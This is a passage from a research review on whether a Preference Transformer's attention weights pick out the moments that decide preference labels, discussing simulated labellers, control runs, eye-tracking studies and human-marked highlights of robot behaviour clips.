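If the agent had missed the key, its return would have been 0 and the label would have been reversed. Removing one step in the treasure zone lowers the return only to 39, and it takes eleven such removals to reverse the label. Picking up the key is therefore the most decisive moment of the run, measured by what would change the label. But it earns no reward, so a network that recovered the rewards perfectly would predict zero reward at that step. In Early and colleagues' best network, the memory takes clearly different values before and after the agent collects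 the key.

A Preference Transformer could express the same rule in two ways. It could give a reward of 1 to each treasure step after the key, a reward of 0 to all other steps, and a weight of 0.01 to every step, for a score of 0.4. Or it could give a reward of 1 only to the step where the agent picks up the key, and give that step a weight of 0.01 times the number of treasure steps that follow, for the same score. The second way is possible because a weight, unlike a reward, can depend on later steps. Both versions describe the same labeller, but only the second has a peak in its weights, a large one at the key.

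Attention in trained transformers can also fall on both events. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a network that predicts the return in a similar task, in which an agent has to pick up a key and reach a door. In the one successful episode plotted, attention was high near both. A researcher who counted only one of these events as decisive would mark the attention at the other as an error, so researchers have to choose which events count before they look at the weights.

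### Attention against known answers

Most tests of attention itself use other kinds of data. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, trained networks on bags of 250 items, with a yes-or-no label for each bag. The items were random points, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. The labels followed one of three rules. A bag was positive if it contained any item of a key kind, if it contained both of two key kinds, or if it contained exactly one of the two. Each network took an attention-weighted average of the items in a bag and classified the result.

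Haab and colleagues chose the five best settings for each task by accuracy, as a researcher who didn't know the decisive instances would have to, and trained 100 networks with each setting. They calculated the AUC of each network's attention weights in positive bags and counted the network as poor if its AUC was below 0.65. For each average, they combined the attention weights of 20 networks.

| Items | Rule | Mean AUC | Single networks that were poor | Averages of 20 that were poor, same settings | Averages of 20 that were poor, mixed settings |
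|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Any key item | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Points | Both kinds | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Points | Exactly one kind | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Any key item | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Both kinds | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | Exactly one kind | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Any key item | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Both kinds | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
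| Cells | Exactly one kind | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention usually identified the key items better than chance, often by a good margin. The AUC may understate how well it did. In tasks where any key item makes a bag positive, about half the items in a positive bag are key items, so a network can classify the bag from a few of them and ignore the rest. This lowers the AUC even though the items the network attends to are relevant.

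Validation accuracy gave little sign of these failures, however. With the simplest rule for points, every network reached 100% accuracy on the validation data. Yet for one group of settings, the AUCs of the best and worst networks differed by 0.74. Since the AUC can't exceed 1, the worst was at most 0.26, so its attention ranked the items largely backwards. For the digits and cells, accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of the attention. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have done little to avoid poor attention.

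Pandey and Vashisht give an example of how something like a backwards ranking can arise. In one of their tasks with three classes, the network treated one class as background. When an object of that class appeared, the highest weight went to an irrelevant part of the input, and the classifier learned to recognise the resulting blend. The network was 100% accurate, but its highest weight was in the right place only about 67% of the time. They also found that a powerful classifier can learn the task while the attention is still nearly uniform, after which nothing forces the attention to improve.

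A more realistic task used mosaics of nine photographs, in which only one picture (a car, a plane or a bird) determined the label. The ordinary network was right about 95% of the time and gave that picture the highest weight about 80% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. But in at least 15% of the mosaics, it chose the right label while giving the highest weight to an irrelevant picture.

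Replacing the softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero, raised the 80% to 91% with no loss of accuracy. Sparse attention may look more convincing because its peaks are sharper, but it can be just as wrong. On a simpler artificial task, a network that selects a single part of each input was 97% accurate but selected the right part only 12% of the time.

### Time series

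Unlike the items in Haab and colleagues' bags, moments in a clip have an order. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) built a closer test in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*. Their WebTraffic dataset simulates visits to a website over 1,008 points in time. A program inserts one of nine disturbances at a random place, or none, and the network has to identify which, if any, was inserted. The best version of their system, MILLET, computes an attention weight and a class prediction separately for each moment, then multiplies them and averages the products. The Preference Transformer combines weights and rewards in a similar way. However, they tested the products, so their results are evidence about each moment's contribution rather than about the weight alone.

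Comparing the explanations with the known answers revealed a fault in the networks. The convolutional layers padded the ends of each series with zeros, which created a false signal and drew the explanations towards the start and finish. Repeating the end values instead reduced the problem. With real data, such a bias might look reasonable. If a maze robot usually reaches its goal near the end of a clip, high weights on late steps would seem to be a response to the goal, even if the padding caused them.

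For one disturbance, a temporary cut in the signal, MILLET mainly highlighted the start and end of the gap. This lowers its score on a test that counts the whole gap as decisive, though the edges may be enough for a network to make its prediction. A predictor's score could fall in the same way for a flip, if it responded to the robot turning over but not to the time the robot then spent on its back.

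*SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) reports the latest scores on WebTraffic. It uses NDCG@n, a measure of how many of the top-ranked moments are truly decisive, with more credit for those near the top and a perfect score of 1. MILLET scored 0.681, and the paper's own, much smaller network scored 0.765. A variant of that network classified more series correctly (95.5% against 93.1%) but located the disturbances slightly less well, scoring 0.750.

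AOPCR, a measure for data whose decisive moments are unknown, tests whether removing moments in order of importance changes the prediction faster than removing them at random. Its value changed by a factor of 4.9 when only the amount of training changed, so a higher value may reflect longer training rather than a better explanation.

### Averaging several models

In Haab and colleagues' experiments, averaging 20 networks with mixed settings removed the poor results in seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, where a positive bag had to contain both kinds of key item, 15.3% and 6.0% of results were still poor. Haab and colleagues suspect that the networks disagreed about which items mattered. Averaging networks from a single group of settings also failed badly in some cases, as would happen if all the networks shared a bias.

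Averaging across preference predictors raises a further difficulty, because each predictor's weights have to be read together with its own rewards. Suppose one predictor gives two moments weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, while another gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and rewards of 0 and 1. Both score the clip 0.9. The averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.5, as are the averaged rewards, and together they give a score of 0.5. The averaged weight curve is flat, which describes neither predictor and hides their disagreement, so it makes sense to plot the individual curves as well.

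### Runs in which the peaks should disappear

If the attention weights peaked at most of a simulated labeller's decisive moments, that would show that training can make the weights pick out such moments. The peaks in a network trained on human labels could still come from something other than those labels. Researchers need negative controls to check for this, which are runs where the effect should be absent.

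The easiest control is an untrained network. Its matrices are random, but its attention weights still depend on the input, and a flip abruptly changes the robot's joint angles and orientation. The attention weights could therefore rise slightly at the flip before any training, and a plot with a stretched vertical axis would make that rise look large. Running the same clips through the network before and after training shows how much of a peak is due to learning.

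Random weights are a weaker control. In a test on image captions, Pandey and Vashisht compared attention with the true outlines of objects. The match was 0.54 (1 is perfect), against 0.24 for 20 random image patches. Part of the gap comes from the shape of the weights, since keeping only the 20 most attended patches lowered the match to 0.43. Random patches are also scattered, while objects are compact and often near the centre of a photograph. Using an untrained network, or attention from a different photograph, would control for some of these differences.

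Another control keeps the clips and randomly shuffles the labels among the pairs. The network can still memorise a few hundred labels, and may produce convincing attention peaks as it does so. Repeating the shuffle and training 19 times gives a range of scores. If the labels had no influence on where the peaks fall, the network trained on the real labels would score higher than all 19 only one time in 20.

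The most informative control uses a scripted teacher that adds up the task's reward with equal weights, giving no extra weight to flips, turns or any other event. If a network trained on its labels has the same attention peaks as one trained on human labels, those peaks can't be evidence that people weight those moments heavily. The same is true of any peak that remains in the other two controls, because none of the control networks were trained on human labels.

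A network can predict this teacher's labels perfectly with uneven attention weights, because its rewards can compensate for them. Training can also favour uneven weights. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses a transformer that predicts an episode's total reward, and treats its attention as credit for each step. The paper argues that if the transformer could work out every step's true reward, its attention would be about equal across steps, since each would have the same predictive power. Because it can't do this from totals alone, it relies on uneven attention as a shortcut to a lower training loss. Attention can therefore peak at some steps even when every step counts equally toward the total.

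Some moments can also matter more than others even when the teacher weights them all equally. The robot-arm tasks have sparse rewards, so the few rewarded steps decide which clip the teacher prefers. An attention peak at the moment of success would correctly show what decided the label, even though it would misrepresent the teacher's weights. This control works best on tasks whose reward changes smoothly, such as walking, where the reward depends mainly on speed.

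Kim and colleagues trained the Preference Transformer on scripted labels for all their tasks, so they had almost everything they needed for this comparison. But they reported only policy scores for these networks, not weight curves.

If the peaks disappeared under all three controls, they would depend on something in the human labels, but that could be either the flip or the standstill that follows it. Two simulated labellers could help to separate these. Both would label the same clips, one rejecting flips and the other rejecting standstills, and the clips would need to include enough cases where only one of the two occurs. If the peaks moved when the rule changed, the weights would be tracking the rule and not just the most conspicuous movement.

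### From programs to people

A simulated labeller's decisive moments may be easier to recover than a person's. The simulated labeller follows one rule, usually judges each clip separately, and makes no mistakes unless the researcher adds them. Researchers can make the test harder with programs that judge by regret, or that judge some pairs by flips and others by distance, as Kim and colleagues instructed people to do. This would show for which kinds of judgement the weights fail to reveal the decisive moments.

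A test with simulated labellers can't show which kind of rule people use. Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with the scripted teacher's, found that the two often disagreed, and warned that evaluation with scripted labels can mislead. A failed test is still informative, because if the weights can't locate flips after training on 1,000 clean labels from a program that judges only by flips, there is little reason to trust them with human labels. A successful test would show that the method can find decisive moments when the labeller follows a rule like the program's. Only experiments on people can establish whether they follow such a rule.

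## Eye tracking while people judge

A simulated labeller follows a rule its programmer already knows, but researchers have to observe people to learn what they respond to. An eye tracker lets them do this without interrupting the judgement. It is a camera that follows the pupils and calculates, dozens or hundreds of times a second, where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Each rest is called a fixation. Researchers add up the fixations on each word of a text or region of a picture, and usually treat longer looking as a sign of closer attention.

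### What gaze can measure in a clip

Readers can spend longer on some words than on others, but a clip played at a fixed speed shows every moment for the same time. Each step of Kim and colleagues' maze clips lasts 0.03 seconds, whether the robot is flipping over or walking steadily. An eye tracker can therefore show where a person looked during a flip, but not that they gave the flip more time than other moments. If someone watched the robot throughout, their looking time would be the same for every step, even if the flip alone decided their choice.

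Gaze is also too coarse to single out one step of a maze clip. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of people comparing still images. Its averages imply fixations of about 0.22 seconds, as long as seven steps of a clip.

When two clips play side by side, the share of viewers looking at the left clip can change from moment to moment, and it may rise when that clip's robot flips. Measuring this share takes many viewers, because each person looks at only one clip at a time. If both robots flip at once, the share may stay at half although both flips matter. People also take in things they don't look at directly, so a viewer might notice a flip out of the corner of an eye. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people evaluating written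 answers to prompts, and these readers' eyes skipped about half the words.

Pupil size is another candidate, since pupils widen with mental effort and excitement. But they also react to brightness, and they widen slowly. With a one-second delay, the response to a flip would appear a third of a clip too late. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded eight groups of readers whose average pupil size ranged from 12 to 18 pixels, so only changes within one person mean much. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and found almost the same average for preferred and rejected answers.

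The most direct measure is how long people spend on each moment when they control the playback. A viewer who replays a flip twice spends three times as long on it as usual, though perhaps only because it was hard to see. Letting people control the playback also changes the task. Kim and colleagues' labellers worked too fast to replay much.

Reaction times can't show which moments a labeller judged by, because a labeller responds only once per pair, whereas the players in Atari-HEAD, the video-game study that Kim and colleagues cite, reacted throughout the game. Players also look at things because they are about to act on them. So did the 15 people in *Gazing at Rewards* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), whose gaze was drawn to valuable items they could collect.

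### How gaze moves before a choice

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a task close to preference labelling. Thirty people each made 60 comparisons, 1,800 in all. Each time, they saw a text prompt with two AI-generated images side by side, chose an image with an arrow key and rated their confidence. They had no time limit and no instructions about what to look for, and took 11 seconds on average.

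The researchers aligned the trials at the key press and examined the four seconds before it. People first split their gaze about evenly between the images. In the final second they looked increasingly at the image they were about to choose, which had about 80% of the image-viewing time by the key press. This shift, called the gaze cascade, was already known from other kinds of choice. It appeared at every level of confidence, and its timing and steepness did not differ significantly between levels.

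Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the choice from gaze and tested it on people outside the training set. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Gaze information | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Location of the first fixation | about 50% |
| All features except the location of the last fixation | 67.6% |
| All features | 75.1% |
| Location of the last fixation alone | 76% |

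The researchers conclude from the 67.6% that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, not only at the end. People did look at the chosen image longer overall, 2.30 seconds against 2.13, and returned to it more often. But the researchers left out only the location of the last fixation, and they don't report removing the final second from the viewing times. If a person spends that second looking only at the images, and the chosen image's share rises steadily from 50% to 80%, the chosen image gets 0.3 seconds more than the other in that second alone. That is more than the whole difference of 0.17 seconds, so much of the 67.6% may still come from the end of the trial. Recalculating every feature without the last second would settle this.

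People also switched their gaze between the images more often when they were less confident: 0.38 times a second with low confidence and 0.31 with high confidence. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. Frequent switching could help researchers find pairs where a labeller had no clear reason for their choice, which are a poor test of importance weights.

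Papadopoulos and colleagues did not analyse which regions people looked at within each image. Their results show that gaze can predict which image a person will pick, but they don't show which part of the image led to the choice. The equivalent for clips would be to predict the label without locating the flip.

### Looking as an effect of choosing, and as a cause

The late shift of gaze may reflect a choice that is already forming. After deciding, a person still has to press the key, and may look at the option they want while doing so. Suppose a viewer sees the left robot flip after one second, chooses the right robot and watches it until the clips end. Gaze on the right clip then peaks at the end, where perhaps nothing happens. A predictor whose weights tended to peak late would match this viewer's gaze without identifying the flip.

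Looking can also influence the choice. Shimojo and colleagues, who described the gaze cascade in 2003, controlled how long people looked at each of two faces and found that people tended to prefer the one they had looked at longer.

The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich and colleagues proposed in 2010, describes how this could happen. A person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses when the total reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. At any instant, the option they are looking at counts in full, while the other counts only at a fraction $\theta$ of its value. If the left and right options have values $v_L$ and $v_R$, the evidence for the left one grows on average in proportion to

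$$v_L-\theta v_R \ \text{ when looking left}, \qquad \theta v_L-v_R \ \text{ when looking right}$$

If $\theta$ is 1, gaze makes no difference. If $\theta$ is 0.3 and both options are worth 5, the rate is 3.5 when the person looks left and −3.5 when they look right. If they spend 60% of the time looking left, the average rate is 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.4 × 3.5 = 0.7, so they will tend to choose the left option although the two are equally good.

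When both options are bad, each worth −5, the same sum gives −0.7, so looking longer at the left option counts against it. If the model holds for bad options, the longer a labeller looks at a flipped robot, the less likely they are to choose it. Looking time, like an attention weight, therefore doesn't show whether its effect is positive or negative.

The reading data support the same conclusion. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent about a fifth of a standard deviation longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, the reverse of the result with images. Word length can't explain the difference, because the preferred answers had slightly longer words, which take more time to read. But the "preferred" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset's annotators, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked.

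Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the same answers through a program that predicts reading times from text alone. It also predicted longer times for rejected answers, with an effect a little over half as large as the one measured in people. Some of the difference in people's reading times therefore probably comes from the wording of the answers rather than from judging them.

If gaze influences choice, a moment can become decisive partly because it catches the eye. For example, a sudden movement may draw viewers' eyes to one robot just as it stumbles, making the stumble count for more in their judgment.

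### Model attention beside human attention

Researchers have compared networks' attention with people's in tasks where people control how long they look. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for questions about photographs. People saw a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and used a mouse, instead of an eye tracker, to sharpen the regions that someone else would need to see to answer the question. A second group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the original photographs, so the first group had mostly picked regions that showed enough to answer the question.

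Das and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 squares, ranked the squares by attention, and correlated the rankings. They repeated the analysis without the human maps that correlated positively with a map highlighting only the centre, because people tend to favour the centre of a picture.

| Compared with human maps | All maps | Centre-favouring maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
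| Co-attention network, word level | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Co-attention network, phrase level | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Co-attention network, question level | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Program that predicts where people look in any picture | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Map of the centre | 0.46 | – |
| Another person's map | 0.62 | – |

The correlation of 0.62 between people is a rough guide to how well a network could do, and the networks fell far short of it. A program that ignored the question scored twice as high as they did, mostly because it favoured the centre of the image. Das and colleagues call it promising that the best network beat this program once the centre-favouring maps were removed, but the network's correlation was only 0.11.

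The end of a clip can be the equivalent of the centre of an image. If robots usually reach the goal near the end, gaze and attention weights may both rise late in every clip. They would then correlate even if they respond to different events.

Eye tracking during reading gives higher correlations, though simple baselines do equally well. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, used recordings of 12 people who read sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment, and sentences from Wikipedia to find relations such as who did what. They compared the time people spent on each word with attention in three transformers. The last layer's attention, averaged over its heads, correlated weakly with gaze or not at all. Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes whose widths are the attention weights,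 and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. Its correlations with gaze were much higher, at about 0.6 for the reviews and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Wikipedia.

The Preference Transformer's importance weights also come from its last attention layer alone, so a measure that covered both layers might match gaze better. However, word rarity correlated with gaze about as well as attention flow did, and better for the reviews. So did the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that doesn't take the reader's task into account. Training BERT on the task didn't bring its attention closer to people's gaze either. People and networks may give more attention to unusual words, whatever the task.

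Brandl and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's predictions depended on the words people looked at. They fed words to a trained BERT a few at a time, starting with those people had looked at longest, and tracked its confidence in the right answer. For sentiment, the order from human gaze worked no better than the order from the E-Z Reader. The best orders came from two small networks whose importance scores matched human gaze less well than attention flow did, so agreement with gaze was a poor guide to which words the prediction depended on.

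Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, found that a network can be accurate without human-like attention. They tracked the eyes of 23 people answering questions about film plots, and calculated how far each network's attention on a plot's words diverged from the distribution of human gaze. They then correlated this divergence with how many of nine trained networks of the same type answered correctly, over 32 plots. The correlation was −0.73 for LSTMs and −0.72 for convolutional networks, so these networks did better on plots where their attention was closer to people's. For XLNet, a transformer, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant. XLNet was the most accurate of the three, at 91%, and its attention diverged from human gaze significantly more than the LSTMs' did.

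These correlations relate the similarity between gaze and attention to the models' success, but they don't measure how similar gaze and attention are. Sood and colleagues chose half the plots because most of the LSTMs and convolutional networks failed on them, and half because most succeeded. The strong correlations may partly reflect other differences between these two sets. XLNet answered almost everything correctly, which left little variation in success to correlate with similarity.

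The OASST-ETC recordings are the most relevant of these data because the readers were comparing answers. Each person read a prompt, read and rated two answers one at a time, and then chose between them. They could skip prompts they didn't feel qualified to judge. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared how long people spent reading each word with the attention it received in 17 models, including three reward models, which predict people's preferences about text.

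The paper plots the correlations instead of listing them. BERT-type models, which had no training on preferences, matched gaze best. The base version of Llama 3.1 generally matched it better than the instruction-tuned version or a reward model built on the same network. We would not expect this pattern if learning preferences made attention more human. The reward models matched gaze better when they received the prompt along with the answer, as the readers had.

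Word length alone correlated with reading time at 0.43, or 0.49 for answers that all three readers in a group had evaluated. It may also inflate the agreement between reading time and model attention. Language models split long words into several tokens, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added up the attention of a word's tokens. A long word would tend to get more attention as well as more reading time, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The researchers also used the layer of each model that correlated best with gaze, which makes every model look somewhat better than it would with a layer chosen in advance. Unlike the Preference Transformer's importance weights, none of this attention multiplies rewards.

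### Reward models that use gaze

Other work gives a reward model gaze data as an extra input. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) adds features such as the reading time and number of fixations for each token, and reports that this raised the accuracy of preference predictions by more than 10%. The features were predicted from the text by programs trained on earlier eye-tracking data, rather than recorded from people reading these answers.

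Since the reward model already receives the same text, predicted gaze can't add information about what a particular labeller did. It may still help, because the gaze-prediction programs have learned which words slow readers down, which the reward model would otherwise have to learn from preference labels.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. Readers of English take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of where they are looking and 14 or 15 to the right, so the researchers spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The reward model learned how far to spread it in each direction. On the OASST1 dataset, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8%.

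The baseline of 69.2% already included gaze features, so the gain comes from spreading them, not from adding gaze. Spreading equally in both directions gave 74.2%, so the resemblance to human vision accounts for little of the gain. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading smooths out noise in the predicted reading times. On two datasets the learned spread was wider to the right, as in human reading, but on a third it was wider to the left.

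Even if a labeller's recorded gaze improved predictions, this would not validate a predictor's importance weights, because a model could predict most labels from the last fixation alone.

### A workable study with behaviour clips

Texts and photographs don't change over time, so these comparisons can't show whether people and a preference predictor single out the same moments. To test that, a study would need new labellers who follow Kim and colleagues' instructions. It would also need pairs of clips that the predictor has not trained on, with flips and turns at varied times.

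Thirty viewers could each judge the same 60 pairs, with the two clips playing side by side in sync. Papadopoulos and colleagues also had 30 people judge 60 pairs each, but spread the trials over 150 pairs, so each pair had 12 viewers on average. A share of gaze near 50% has a standard error of 14 percentage points with 12 viewers and 9 points with 30, which averaging over windows of ten steps would reduce a little further.

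Researchers have to convert the predictor's weights to the same form as the gaze data. If the left clip has a weight of 0.03 at some step and the right clip 0.01, the left clip has 75% of their combined weight, which can serve as its predicted share of gaze. Researchers should repeat the comparison using the size of $w_t(r_t-S)$, since a moment with a high weight may have little effect on the score. The eyes take roughly a fifth of a second to reach a new event, so gaze should lag behind the weights. Researchers should set the lag using separate pairs, because choosing whichever lag fits best afterwards would inflate the agreement.

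Viewers should choose only after both clips have ended and the screen has gone blank, to keep the gaze cascade out of the data. Some will still decide early and watch their favourite. Where viewers disagree about a pair, researchers can average the gaze of those who chose left and those who chose right, giving each group equal weight, so that the two groups' drifts toward their favourites largely cancel.

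As part of the same comparison, a second group of viewers could control the playback of one clip at a time. Researchers can compare how long these viewers spend on each step directly with that clip's attention weights.

Agreement between viewers limits how closely any predictor can match their measured gaze. To estimate this limit, researchers can split the viewers at random into two halves and correlate the halves' gaze curves. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard correction for doubling the number of viewers gives a reliability of 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 for the whole group. Even a perfect predictor of where people tend to look would then correlate with the measured gaze at only √0.67 = 0.82, so a correlation of 0.4 for the weights would be about half of what is possible. If the halves' curves are uncorrelated, researchers can't learn anything about the weights from this test.

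The weights should also improve predictions of gaze beyond what simple explanations achieve. A program can measure how much each clip's picture changes at every step and how strongly the robot stands out from its background. Researchers can combine these measures with the average gaze curve over all pairs, which is the counterpart of people's tendency to look at the centre of photographs, to form a baseline. They can then test on new pairs whether adding the weights improves the prediction. They should report the agreement between weights and gaze both with and without the baseline, because a labeller may object to the conspicuous movement itself, such as a flip.

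A further control is to slide each weight curve in time by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, which preserves the curve's shape. Shuffling the individual time steps would make the control too easy to beat, because real weights and real gaze both change smoothly. The real curves should agree with gaze better than nearly all of, say, 999 shifted sets. Swapping in the weights of a different pair also preserves the usual timing, which tests whether the agreement goes beyond a shared tendency to peak late.

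Finally, another group should watch the same clips without judging them, perhaps while counting the robots' steps. Brandl and colleagues found that transformers' attention matched people's gaze better during ordinary reading than during reading for a task, so attention can agree with gaze for reasons unrelated to the task. If the people counting steps look at the flips as much as the labellers do, and the weights match both groups' gaze equally well, the match probably comes from what is easy to notice in the clips.

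## Asking people which moments mattered

Gaze can show that a labeller watched a flip closely, but the labeller may still have chosen by distance. Researchers can also ask labellers why they chose a clip. Kim and colleagues, who labelled their own clips, could have marked the moments behind each choice with a little extra time per pair. Others have collected reasons from labellers, mostly to train better reward models. Researchers can check attention weights against a stated reason only if it refers to a particular time in the clip and is the real reason for the choice.

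### Marks and tags

The most direct method is to let people mark the clip. *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Holk, 2025) introduces highlights, which let a user show which part of a robot's behaviour was good and which was bad. An ordinary preference label treats everything in the preferred clip as preferred, and highlights are meant to correct this. Unlike attention weights, they also show whether a moment was good or bad.

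*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) proposes that people choosing between two clips also mark the timesteps in each that mattered to their choice. Marking individual sensor readings would be more precise, but a robot's state may combine camera and laser-scanner data, which most people can't read. In the paper's experiments, however, a program supplied both the preferences and the marks, so the results don't show how people would use the method.

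Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, considered checking their network's weights against states that people had identified as critical, but judged the expertise and huge amount of annotation this would take to be infeasible. Their network, like the Preference Transformer, learns a weight for each state from preferences. To test the weights without human marking, they remove the states with the highest weights from recordings of an expert, 10% at a time up to 40%, and train an agent to imitate what remains. The worse the agent does, the more important the removed states were. The learned weights did better on this test than the sizes of the learned rewards. But the test measures which states an agent needs to see to do the task well, and labellers may have based their preferences on something else.

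The time that marking takes is a serious objection if the marks are for training, but much less so if they are only for a test. If five people each marked 100 clips at half a minute per clip, they would need about four hours in total.

Choosing reasons from a list is quicker still. In Nayak and colleagues' dataset of 350 comparisons, labellers could select several tags for each preferred path. But a tag such as "safe clearance" has no time attached, so it might refer to one narrow gap between obstacles or to the entire drive. Their model can't recover the time either. It averages its internal vectors over the clip before predicting the tags, so shuffling the steps would not change the predicted tags.

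The tags also seem to have achieved little that a simpler method could not. Nayak and colleagues trained reward models with and without the tags, and with and without a penalty that keeps the rewards small and smooth over time. They then trained vehicles on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned one. Three annotators compared the resulting paths without knowing which model had produced them.

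| Reward model trained with | Success, learned reward × 0.1 | Annotators' approval | Success, learned reward × 0.2 | Annotators' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and tags | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All of these | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The tags helped a lot when there was no penalty. With the penalty, adding them barely changed the annotators' approval, and success rose in one case and fell in the other. So the tags may have helped partly by steadying the training, which they could do even if the reasons weren't true.

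### From a written reason to a stretch of video

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) let people explain their choices in their own words, then tried to work out which moments the explanations referred to (*PREDILECT*). The participants watched videos of a simulated robot moving among three people to reach a star.

After choosing one of two videos, each participant was asked why they preferred it. The chosen video stayed on the screen so they could watch it again, and they could leave the answer blank if they weren't sure. One example explanation was that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace".

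The language model GPT-4 received this text and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature the text mentioned, it had to give a sentiment (positive or negative) and a level (high or low). Here it returned high distance to people and low speed, both positive. A program then calculated each feature at every step of the preferred clip and found the fixed-length stretch where the feature was highest or lowest. These stretches became the highlights. Two extra terms in the training loss were intended to raise the rewards of positive highlights and lower those of negative ones.

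Holk and colleagues recruited 43 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 40, 20 gave explanations as well as preferences, and 20 gave only preferences. Each participant judged 20 pairs, imagining themselves as the people in the scene and considering both their own comfort and how well the robot reached its goal. Participants had no preference in 13.75% of comparisons. The explanation group explained 61% of the preferences they expressed.

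Explanations evidently contain information that helps training. The robot trained with them reached a reward just above 0.8, while the robot trained on preferences alone reached about 0.6. In two simulated tasks, where a program supplied preferences and features with some deliberate errors, the method also learned faster with 200 comparisons than ordinary preference learning did with 400.

These highlights have a basic flaw as a standard for judging attention weights, though, because no participant ever pointed to a moment. The program chose the moments by a rule, and the rule can miss what people meant. In the example, it highlights the stretch where the robot was farthest from everyone. But a person who is glad the robot didn't come close to hitting anyone was probably thinking of the moment when it passed closest to people. The rule also searches only the preferred clip. In the maze pair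 from the start of this account, the flip happened in the rejected clip, so the method could not have highlighted it.

Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's readings of the explanations with those of a human labeller. GPT-4 was right about the features 86% of the time, the sentiment 77% and the level 80%. These percentages fit a sample of 35 explanations, or a multiple of 35, so the check may have been small. GPT-4 had the most trouble with speed. Another participant also praised a robot for moving "at a slower pace", but GPT-4 returned high speed as a negative, so the program would have highlighted the fastest part of the preferred video as a fault. The check tested only whether GPT-4 understood the text, not whether the highlighted stretch was the one the participant had in mind.

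Optional explanations are also a selective sample. Participants gave none for about two in five preferences, and they may well have known least about their reasons for those choices.

### Scoring the weights against people's marks

A better test would compare the weights with moments that people marked themselves, on clips the predictor has not trained on. Suppose a labeller marks a robot's flip at steps 40 to 49 of a 100-step clip, and the ten highest importance weights fall on steps 44 to 53. Six of those ten steps were marked, so the top-ten precision is 0.6. The overlap is the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in either, which is 6/14, or 0.43. A ten-step peak at a random position would average about 0.1 on both measures.

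Precision depends heavily on how many steps people mark. If someone marks 60 of the 100 steps, random weights will have a precision of 0.6 on average, so researchers should report the share of steps marked alongside precision.

Overlap heavily penalises small timing errors. The peak in the example is only four steps (0.12 seconds) late, and few people could mark a video that accurately. Learned quantities can also be imprecise about timing. When Zhang and Kashima examined the states to which their network assigned high importance in the video game *BeamRider*, they concluded that the learned reward left the exact start of events uncertain. Their training also penalises differences between neighbouring weights, which would blur the edges of a peak. One remedy is to count the highest peak as a hit if it falls within ten steps of a mark. A random peak would then hit a ten-step mark in the middle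 of the clip 30% of the time, so any baseline needs the same margin.

One baseline that requires no learning always picks the last ten steps, and another picks the ten with the fastest movement. Both could score well, because people may well often mark the end of a clip, which shows whether the robot reached the goal, and a flip is probably among the fastest movements in its clip. The attention weights would have to beat both baselines, especially on clips where the baselines fail, to show that training on preferences has added something. A clip of a robot running down a corridor and later tipping over slowly would be a good test.

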